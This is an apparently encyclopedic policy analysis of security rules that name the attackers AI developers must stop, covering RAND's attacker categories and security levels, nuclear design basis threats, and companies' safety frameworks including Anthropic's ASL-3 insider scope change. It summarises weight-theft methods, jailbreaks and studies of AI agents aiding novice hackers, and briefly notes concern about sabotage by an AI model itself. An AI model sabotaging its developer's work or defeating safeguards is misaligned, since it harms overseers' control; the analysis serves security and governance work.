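# Proposals to Define AI Developers' Security Requirements by the Attackers They Must Stop

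## How a security requirement can name its attacker

An attacker-specified requirement is a security rule that specifies the kind of attacker a company must be able to stop, such as an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service. The more familiar kind of rule is attacker-agnostic, meaning that it lists practices to follow or requires reasonable protection without specifying which attackers the protection must stop. Since 2023, researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed attacker-specified requirements for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Most of these proposals concern the theft of a model's weights.

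### What a thief gains from model weights

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that encode what the model can do. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. For a frontier model, the file takes up terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts, argued for concentrating on the weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive about a model: the data, the research and the computing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the file avoids these expenses and then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent for roughly 750 words, and the thief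 might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Theft also ends the developer's control over how people use the model. Ordinary customers reach it over the internet, through the developer's filters, and the developer can close the account of anyone who misuses it. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on to others, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists this danger alongside the commercial loss. RAND knew of one irreversible leak, and possibly a second, of a model that was among the strongest then available, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Those leaks show that weights can escape, but they are weak evidence of how much harm a leak of a much stronger model would do.

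The sheer size of the file helps the defender, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a short document. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the developer cannot simply lock the file in a disconnected vault. (Where a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, there is nothing left to steal.)

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without touching its weights. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based AI firms had run large distillation campaigns against the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). In distillation, the attacker collects a model's outputs and trains a different model on them (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The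 original weights never leave the developer's servers, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have stopped these campaigns. The campaigns do suggest how much foreign competitors want the abilities of these models.

### Why a developer may buy too little security

A developer has a commercial reason to guard weights it has paid for, but it bears only part of the cost of losing them. Suppose a measure would cut the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points, and a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $10 billion in cyberattacks and other misuse. (These figures are invented.) The measure is then worth $100 million a year to the developer and $600 million a year to society as a whole. If it costs $300 million a year, a developer that considers only its own finances will reject it.

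In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared security regimes across US industries. They found that the rules for nuclear plants and chemical sites were based on the concern that a breach could hurt outsiders more than the firm. They argued that competition makes this problem worse in AI, because security work slows a company down, and a company that suspects its rivals of skimping on it has a reason to skimp too. They particularly doubted that market incentives would be enough to protect against highly capable states.

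They also gave the case for leaving developers alone. Leading companies have money, skilled staff and reputations to protect, and several have published safety frameworks, which tie a model's capabilities to the safeguards the company will apply. Strict rules could shut out smaller firms, or slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on. There is little record of AI security lapses doing great public harm, so the argument for intervention depends largely on forecasts of how dangerous the models will become. Someone who thinks the $10 billion in the example should be close to zero has little reason to want more security than the market supplies.

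### Three ways to write the duty

A legislator who wants more can write a list of controls, which are individual measures such as a hardware login key or a limit on outgoing data. The payment card industry's standard works largely this way. The legislator can instead impose a general duty of reasonable protection and let companies, regulators and courts work out what it means. A third option is to name an attacker and require the company to defeat it. This is an outcome-based standard, a rule that sets the result and lets the company choose the means. Many outcome-based standards don't name an attacker. The US programme for high-risk chemical plants had 18 such standards, with aims such as deterring theft and controlling access.

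To illustrate the differences, suppose a developer called Larkfield keeps two terabytes of weights on its servers, in a file that 40 of its engineers can read. A criminal group offers one of those engineers $500,000 to copy the file. A state intelligence service also wants it. The service knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found, can get into the firm that supplies Larkfield's network equipment, and can work on the theft for several years.

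**A list of controls.** The law could require hardware login keys, encrypted storage, background checks at hiring, and a cap of 50 gigabytes a day on what any one account can send out of the network. Larkfield can budget for these controls, and an inspector can confirm them quickly. They do some good against the bribed engineer. The engineer already has a login key and passed the background check years before the bribe, but the cap stretches the copying over 40 days, and somebody may notice. However, the list doesn't require anyone to watch for the copying, and an engineer who can carry a drive out of the building can ignore the cap. The list requires nothing extra against the intelligence service. If the service gets in through doctored network equipment, Larkfield loses its weights even though it complied fully with the law.

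One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that prescriptive rules were easier to understand and comply with. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and one warned that companies tick the boxes and assume they are secure. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulatory approaches to frontier AI, noted considerable uncertainty about which AI-specific attacks are feasible and which defences work against them. Prescriptive rules for AI security would therefore be based partly on guesses.

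Under a duty of **reasonable protection**, Larkfield owes roughly what a careful company in its position would do. Bribing staff is an old tactic and restricting access to a file is fairly cheap, so a court would probably hold it against Larkfield that 40 people could read the file unsupervised. Larkfield may learn only after the theft whether it should have cut that number to ten, or to none without a colleague's approval. Against the intelligence service, the duty is very uncertain. Larkfield will argue that no company of its size could have kept such an attacker out and that its competitors do no more than it does, and both claims may be true. If "reasonable" means what is customary in an industry that underinvests in security, the duty will require only the level of protection that made a law seem necessary.

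**A named attacker.** Now suppose the law requires Larkfield to stop a criminal group that has $1 million and the willing help of one employee. Larkfield must assume that the engineer takes the money, and must therefore ensure that no single person can copy the weights. It might require two people to approve each access, or put the weights behind an interface that lets engineers run the model without reading the file. RAND pointed out that most uses of the weights do not need flexible access to the whole file. An inspector can then test the defence by giving a hired team one engineer's credentials and watching whether the file gets out. But the law still does not require any defence against two bribed engineers acting together or against the intelligence service.

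If the law names the intelligence service instead, Larkfield would have to do much more. It would have to vet its suppliers, treat its own hardware as untrustworthy, and isolate the weights as far as it can while still serving customers online. It would also have to plan for bribery, because an intelligence service can recruit insiders, people with authorised access who misuse it or act under pressure. Larkfield might spend heavily and still fail. Success would also be hard to prove, because a hired team's failure to get in is only modest evidence that an agency with secret tools would fail too. The uncertainty that *From Principles to Rules* describes is as much a problem for this approach as for a list, since an inspector who does not know which attacks are feasible cannot certify that they would all fail.

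A law can combine the approaches, and Mitch and colleagues found that such hybrids are common. For example, it could name an attacker that developers of the most dangerous models must be able to stop, and also require every developer to have a short list of controls.

### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators have for decades named attackers in a design basis threat, an official description of the adversary an operator must protect against. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had one in its rules since 1979 and requires licensed plants to defend against it "with high assurance". Each plant devises its own defence, which the NRC reviews and approves. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) sets out the steps. Government agencies collect intelligence on possible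 adversaries and screen out those without the capability or the motive to do serious harm. They adjust the remaining descriptions for cost and caution, then give the result to the operator, who turns it into attack scenarios and designs protection against them. The guide's model form has blanks for the number of attackers, their funding, weapons and tools, and whether an insider helps them actively or passively. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* described an update to the US version that covered well-trained groups willing to kill or be killed, attacking by land, by water or over the internet, but not from the air.

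The description also marks where the operator's main responsibility ends. Under the IAEA guidance, the government sets a level of attacker capability above which the state takes the lead, because a company may not have enough resources to defend against such attackers. The operator may still have to assist. NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) sets a related limit in American law by excusing applicants for reactor licences from designing specifically against attacks by an enemy of the country, including foreign governments.

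AI resembles nuclear power in ways that help explain why people applied the idea to it. A reactor and a set of dangerous model weights can both hurt people who have no say in the company's security budget. In both industries, the government tends to know more about the attackers and the company more about its own systems, and a design basis threat uses this by having the government define the attacker and the company design the defense. An important difference is that proposals for AI developers often aim at foreign intelligence services, while the nuclear rules leave attacks by foreign governments largely to the state. Whether a developer could stop such a service without government help is disputed. Nuclear operators still had detailed lists of requirements to follow, even though their rules named the attacker. In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed moving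 physical security from prescriptive rules towards performance-based ones.

### Four questions to put to a proposal

Mitch and colleagues concluded that a security regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement, and that it works less well when any of these is weak. These four elements raise four questions about a rule that names an attacker.

The developer or a government could name the attacker. A developer may be tempted to choose an attacker it can already stop. To prevent a similar mistake, the IAEA tells governments not to drop an adversary from a threat description merely because existing defences would defeat it. Governments have better intelligence than developers, but they can be slow. For example, US officials went more than a decade without updating the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

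A requirement has to describe its attacker exactly, because a "sophisticated attacker" could be a gifted student or an agency with thousands of staff. RAND's five categories of attack operation, from amateurs to the most capable states, are an attempt at a shared vocabulary. A usable description also has to specify whether the attacker has inside help. However, publishing a precise description shows attackers what a company need not prepare for. The IAEA wants design basis threats handled as sensitive information, but a public statute can keep such details secret only by leaving them to a confidential document.

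Both self-assessments and outside checks can miss security failures. The US Department of Defense at first let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules, but audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication, one of the most basic controls. Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies under the payment card industry's security standard missed known vulnerabilities. Both examples involve specified controls, which are far easier to check than a claim that a company could defeat an intelligence service.

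The law has to define failure before it can set a penalty. If only an actual theft counts, the penalty comes when nobody can get the weights back, so a regulator would need power to act on a failed test or an inadequate plan. It might then fine the company, withdraw a licence or contract, or publish the company's name, all of which require legal authority. Some American electricity companies did not fully follow their industry's voluntary reliability standards, and in 2005 Congress provided for penalties. The chemical plant programme lost its statutory authority in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce it.

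## RAND's attacker categories and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for these requirements comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five colleagues published in 2024 after an interim version the year before. Some developers had published safety frameworks by then, but RAND noted that these had no concrete plans for security measures. Nevo's team wanted companies and policymakers to share an understanding of how much protection a given set of measures provides. It sorted attack operations into five classes, listed methods of stealing weights, estimated which classes could use each method, and worked out a level of protection to match each class.

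### Five classes of attack operation

The classes are operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each describes the people, time and money behind a single operation, and what the attackers have before they start.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the company |
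| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less expertise | Several months for the professionals | Up to $1 million for the professionals, much less for the insider | The professionals have major attack infrastructure but no access. The insider has significant access |
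| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, and state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, and the same state resources |

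The category titles are only examples, and the definitions take precedence where the two conflict. The categories are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes the abilities of all lower categories.

The categories describe operations, so the same attacker can appear in several of them. A capable hacking group that sends one attack to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation, but if it spends months on a single company it may reach OC3. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Whether a developer faces OC4 or OC5 therefore depends on both which state is attacking and how much it wants the weights. A law that named only a country would not specify which of the two the developer must stop.

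The budgets also understate the cost of state operations. RAND gave the example of a way to break into the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can reuse it for very little, so a $10 million operation may use tools that cost far more than $10 million to create.

### How the experts scored the attacks

Nevo's team listed 38 attack methods in nine groups: running unauthorised code, stealing login credentials, undermining the system that controls access, bypassing that system, exploiting weaknesses peculiar to AI, reaching well-protected data or networks, breaking in physically, attacking through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people. The team included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several of those experts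 testified to uses that were not public.

Of the 32 interviewees, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six were national security officials. The others worked in the security industry, did independent AI research or studied insider threats. The company staff knew the systems best, but their employers would also have to pay for any security level that became compulsory.

The experts estimated the chance that a single operation in each category would succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. They assumed the target was an average technology company with widely available security products. They counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. A score is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a complete theft from a well-defended developer.

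The scores are also less exact than they look, because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND could not calculate a true average, so it described the results as a rough centre of expert opinion.

Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Getting an agent hired by the developer scores 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5. A military takeover of the premises scores 1 for every category except OC5, for which it scores 2.

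Ten of the 38 methods score above 1 for amateurs. The number rises to 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and 38 for OC5. The largest increase is at OC3, where a developer has to start guarding against bribery, extortion and intruders in its buildings. Only one more method scores above 1 for OC5 than for OC4, but defense becomes much harder because OC5 operations have the top score on 20 methods, compared with nine for OC4.

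### From attackers to levels of protection

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the category of attack it should defeat. For each level, it also described a benchmark, a sample system with the minimum measures that such protection would probably require. The team assigned each measure to the level matching the lowest category that scored above 1 for the attack the measure was meant to counter. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so measures against bribery start at SL3. Measures against planted employees start at SL4. The team adjusted the results over several rounds of consultation, so the benchmarks do not follow from the scores alone.

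A score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20%, so the cut-off on its own would let a level omit defences against a method that works one time in six.

| Level | What the system should do | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "Likely thwart" amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, commercial security products, basic staff training | None specified |
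| SL2 | "Likely thwart most" professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, testing by outsiders | None specified |
| SL3 | "Likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | No direct reading of the weights, an insider threat programme, at least two dozen security staff or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger | Two |
| SL4 | "Likely thwart most" standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Physically separate storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, about 100 or more security staff | Four |
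| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations (OC5) | Extreme isolation of every copy of the weights | Eight |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and the burden rises steeply. Larkfield, the invented developer with two terabytes of weights, has an engineer who has taken a bribe. SL2 would not require Larkfield to plan for this engineer, and RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

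At SL3, Larkfield would have to stop its engineers from reading the weights directly. It could let them run their own code on a secure server while limiting the data that leaves it to, for example, less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. At 1%, or 20 gigabytes a year for Larkfield, an engineer would need a century to copy the whole file, compared with 40 days under the daily cap in the earlier example. RAND advised setting the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller, because a thief might settle for a compressed copy or part of the model. SL3 would also allow no more than 20 people to make authorised copies, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy.

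To meet SL4, Larkfield would have to let its security team veto product decisions, even commercially important ones. At least ten members of that team would need direct experience of state-level attacks, and Larkfield would also have to vet its investors. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

An independent layer is a defence that the security team believes will hold even if every other layer has failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they treat the whole system as having failed. Suppose, in an invented example, that an attacker has a 30% chance of defeating any given layer. If the layers are independent, the attacker has a 9% chance of getting through two, about 0.8% for four, and less than 0.01% for eight. But if there is also a 5% chance that the attacker recruits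 an administrator who can switch off all the layers, the chance of getting through eight is slightly more than 5%. Going from four layers to eight is therefore of little use unless the developer has also made sure that no one person, supplier or software flaw can defeat them all.

### What "thwart" would mean in law

The wording of the levels gets weaker towards the top. A system at SL1 or SL3 can "likely thwart" its attackers, and one at SL2 or SL4 can likely thwart "most" of their operations, but a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers. This is an honest way to express uncertainty in a research report, but in a statute it would let a company comply by making a plausible claim, even if a foreign intelligence service then took the weights.

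"Likely" is also hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' policies, pointed out that the categories quantify the attacker but the levels give no probability of stopping it. If a court took "likely" and "most" each to mean just over half, a system could satisfy the SL4 wording with slightly better than even odds against slightly more than half of standard state operations and no chance against the rest. It would then stop only about a quarter of them.

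A requirement that sets a probability would also need to set a period of time or a number of attempts. The scores are for a single operation, and RAND cautioned that the chance of at least one success rises if there are many. Suppose a certain kind of operation has a 5% chance of getting past a developer's defences and stealing the weights (also an invented figure). If the attackers make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To lower that chance to 10%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate of each attempt to about one in 190.

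Real attempts affect one another. After a failed attack, the developer may fix a weakness, which lowers the next attack's odds of success, or the attackers may learn the network's layout, which raises those odds. However, a state that can run more than 100 such operations a year can try again, and the public will care whether the weights were ever stolen.

A low success rate would be very hard to verify by testing. If a hired team tried 20 times and failed every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.5% would require almost 600 attempts, all of them failures, and each attempt at the OC4 level means 100 people working for a year. An inspector would have to rely mainly on design reviews, tests of individual layers and expert judgement. A law could still use an attacker category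 to set the goal, but it would need to specify separately what evidence is good enough.

RAND did not write the levels to serve as security requirements. It described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and said they should inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. It also warned that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and even controversial. The levels also do not specify how much security a given model needs. Some developers still cite them in their safety frameworks.

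### One scale for very different attackers

Putting every attacker on one scale makes it easy to match more dangerous models with stronger security, but it groups attackers who have little in common. OC3 includes both a ten-person criminal group with $1 million and no access to the company, and a disgruntled researcher who has no budget but works with the weights every day. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. But the measures only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets, so a developer with good reason to fear criminals more than its own staff would still have to pay for both.

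It is also unclear whether an SL3 system must stop the criminals and the insider working together. The criminals in the definition start without access, and the insider has far fewer resources. The criminals can bribe someone, which is one of the 38 methods, but criminals and a senior researcher who plan the theft together from the beginning are more dangerous than either would be alone. The scores do not settle this, because each one describes whichever OC3 attacker is best at that method. The IAEA's model form for a design basis threat avoids the problem by covering inside help separately.

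Some other classifications treat the dimensions separately. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one with twelve types of actor, such as criminals and terrorists, and a separate seven-step measure of sophistication. In another, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, distinguished individuals from groups and graded their abilities in AI research, model training, model customisation and biology.

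These extra dimensions matter because an attacker's skill at stealing weights is a poor guide to what it would do with them. A terrorist group that includes a trained biologist and a gang that wants a ransom could both be OC3, but the terrorists might do far more harm with a stolen model. But three separate five-step measures would give a legislator 125 combinations to choose from, many of which could not be ranked against each other. A single scale from 1 to 5 is much easier to write into a law, which probably helps explain its appeal.

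The scale also leaves out attacks by a developer's own government. Most of the analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign state trying to copy the weights secretly. RAND noted that protecting the weights would be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and differed over SL3 mostly in the details, but they disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. A law requiring SL4 or SL5 would waste a great deal of money if the first group is right. If the second group is right, a developer could meet the full SL5 benchmark and still have little protection against the attackers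 it was meant to stop.

They also disagreed about particular measures, especially those that would slow down work. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They overwhelmingly agreed that sound basic infrastructure was valuable, as was confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a program is using it.

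Secrecy may explain part of the disagreement. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Someone who judges only from published cases will tend to underestimate states. But the experts who know about the secret cases cannot show their evidence, so outsiders must decide how much to trust them. I expect the same difficulty in any public hearing on a rule that named OC5.

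A requirement based on SL3 would therefore rest on fairly broad expert agreement, while one based on SL4 or SL5 would depend on judgements that well-informed people dispute.

### Stronger tools for weaker attackers

The categories fix each team's size, time and budget, but a team's abilities change with its tools. RAND marked seven of the 38 attack methods as likely to change very rapidly, including all five AI-specific methods and social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attacker). Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the change extends beyond those seven.

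*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a set of hacking exercises, and half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest exercise, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical skills, but the effects on completion were generally too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI, so the models apparently did not turn amateurs into capable hackers.

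Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs by itself, using models available to the public in April 2026. It solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck. An OC1 attacker, an amateur with several days and $1,000, would spend about 2% of that budget on the whole set. Even people with some security background had failed the harder exercises when given eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025.

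This shows that a team's size and budget have become a poor guide to what it can do. But it does not mean that an amateur can now steal from a frontier developer. The exercises used vulnerable systems that nobody was monitoring for intruders, and Sperisen and colleagues pointed out that AI may be helping defenders too.

Reports of real attacks support the same conclusion. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that the leading agents can find previously unknown software flaws on their own, and that relatively unsophisticated criminals have profited from developing and selling AI-generated ransomware. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disrupted an espionage campaign in which the attackers had an AI agent coordinate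 the work. Anthropic's analysis gave the campaign a risk score of 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. Counting the people involved or their techniques would not have revealed what made the campaign dangerous.

If the experts scored the methods again, some defences would probably move to lower levels. In 2024, finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw scored 1 for amateurs and 2 for OC2, so defences against it first appeared at SL2. If an AI agent now gives an amateur more than a 20% chance of doing this, those defences belong in SL1.

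A law that named OC3 would have to specify whether it meant ten professionals with the tools of 2024 or with the best tools currently available. If it meant the tools of 2024, the requirement would become outdated as attackers improve. If it meant current tools, every developer's legal duty would grow whenever someone released a better agent, and the developer might not find out by how much until after an attack. A regulator could help with both problems by revising the requirement regularly. Meserole argued that the latest gains continue a trend visible for several years, and if so, the regulator could plan many of its revisions in advance.

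### From weights to ideas

The definitions have not changed so far. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the 2024 figures for people, time and money and applied the five categories to the theft of algorithmic insights. These are techniques or know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new training method. Because of such improvements, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who steals a model's weights gets one working model, while a stolen insight could improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the computing power and staff to use it.

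Insights are harder to protect than weights because some are small enough to share in a short conversation, which a limit on outgoing data would not stop. Brass-Gershovich's team kept the 38 attack methods and added six, including drawing secrets out of people in conversation, looking over their shoulders, and obtaining information from former employees. Twenty experts contributed through a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person. They gave yes-or-no ratings, which the team combined into scores from 1 to 5, so a 4 in this study may not mean the same as a 4 in 2024.

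The team defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and renamed the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for "weight") to keep the two sets apart. The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that as few people as possible have all of it. At ISL2, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 requires formal compartments, ISL4 separates them with encryption, and at ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. ISL5 also includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The experts again agreed most about the lower levels. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures such as shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

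Brass-Gershovich and colleagues left developers to decide which insights to protect and how strongly. A developer that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights might reasonably aim for WSL4 for the weights and only ISL2 for its insights. A rule that specifies an attacker therefore has to specify the asset as well. Larkfield could meet a legal requirement to protect its weights from an OC4 operation and still leak its training method because an engineer talked too freely at a conference.

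## Which attackers developers' own safety frameworks say they will stop

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. Insiders were the only attackers the promise named. That September, Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework. It aimed to secure its next class of models so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states would find it expensive to do so. Other companies published frameworks after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counted twelve by the end of 2025.

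Under most frameworks, the developer chooses some dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. Once a model has such an ability, or comes close, the developer applies stronger safeguards, including stronger security. The attackers a developer plans to stop therefore usually depend on what its model can do. The EU and several US states have since built frameworks into their rules, but developers still write the frameworks.

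| Company and version | What calls for stronger security | Attackers named | What the company excludes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with chemical or biological weapons, automated AI research | Opportunistic thieves at the lowest threshold, top-tier states and the company's own chief executive at the highest | The highest standards are recommendations to the whole industry |
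| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, faster AI research | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, then leading states once AI can fully automate research | States, for every threshold but the last |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | None | The choice of attacker |
| Meta, 2025 | High or critical risk from cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons | None | The choice of attacker |
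| xAI, 2025 | No particular ability | A motivated non-state actor | States |
| Microsoft, 2025 | High or critical risk from weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | The attacker for critical-risk models |
| Amazon, 2025 | Critical ability in weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research | Malicious actors in general | Their skill and resources |

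Anthropic and Google DeepMind use RAND's levels. The other five companies did not set a RAND level in the 2025 versions of their frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares these versions with the frameworks of seven other companies. Microsoft came closest to setting a level because it named cybercrime groups and insiders, the attackers in RAND's OC3. For its most dangerous models, it listed likely measures, such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on outgoing data, and wrote that security practice still had to mature. xAI's "motivated non-state actor" could mean a hobbyist or a syndicate with $1 million. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, so the cost of a defence could reduce what Meta was obliged to do.

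An unusual strength of OpenAI's framework is that it requires extra safeguards for a model with a Critical ability during development, whether or not any customer will ever use the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of models that companies use internally, welcomed this requirement but found the details of the extra security vague or missing.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

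Anthropic's list of attackers was the most detailed. It was part of the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal those models' weights.

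The attackers in scope for Anthropic were hacktivists (hackers with a political cause), criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. State programmes were also in scope if they used broad, untargeted techniques, such as sending the same malicious email to thousands of firms. Anthropic excluded state programmes that targeted it specifically, whether with a new combination of techniques or by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that had state-level resources and could exploit software flaws nobody else knew about.

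This scope roughly includes RAND's OC3 and excludes OC4 and OC5, but Anthropic defines it by the attacker's technique, while RAND defines its categories by the attacker's resources. A state agency that sends a mass email is in scope, but if the email fails and the agency spends the next six months studying Anthropic's network, it falls out of scope, even though its people and motive are the same. A security team can use this distinction to set priorities, but it would make a poor legal standard because a company that lost its weights to a state could nearly always argue that the attack was targeted.

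Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected the models to add little to their ability to do harm. A country with its own weapons laboratories has less use for a model that helps beginners. But anyone who steals the weights can pass them on, which could let a terrorist group use a model it could not have stolen itself.

Anthropic planned to show that it met the standard by modeling the threats, comparing its controls with established security frameworks, auditing a sample of those controls and having independent experts attack its systems. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the evidence was enough.

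### The change on insiders

Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025. Before then, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" insider. Anthropic counted employees as sophisticated if they had continuing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. At Larkfield, the invented developer from the earlier examples, that definition would cover all 40 engineers who can read the file, so the standard would not require Larkfield to stop the one who takes a $500,000 bribe. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

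The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. Anthropic thought the danger from weapons-related models depended on many people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to make this possible. It also judged that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly change the risk. For models that automate research, its main worry was sabotage by the model itself, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

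The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable as a comparison of probabilities, but leaked weights do longer-lasting damage. A developer can block a jailbreak once it learns of one, but it cannot recall weights that an employee has posted online. The small number of capable employees is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a thief has to recruit only one, and RAND's experts thought bribery would probably help an OC3 attacker.

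Anthropic's actual controls were probably better than the exclusion suggests. Anthropic's (2026) update log for the policy includes a non-binding list of ASL-3 security plans from October 2024. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and would need a stated reason, a hardware key and a colleague's approval. Researchers would work through tools that did not expose the weights, and the security team would plant fake weights to catch intruders. A developer can thus keep controls that hinder a bribed engineer while withdrawing its promise to stop one, but outsiders then have fewer commitments to hold it to.

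### What the 2026 rewrite kept and dropped

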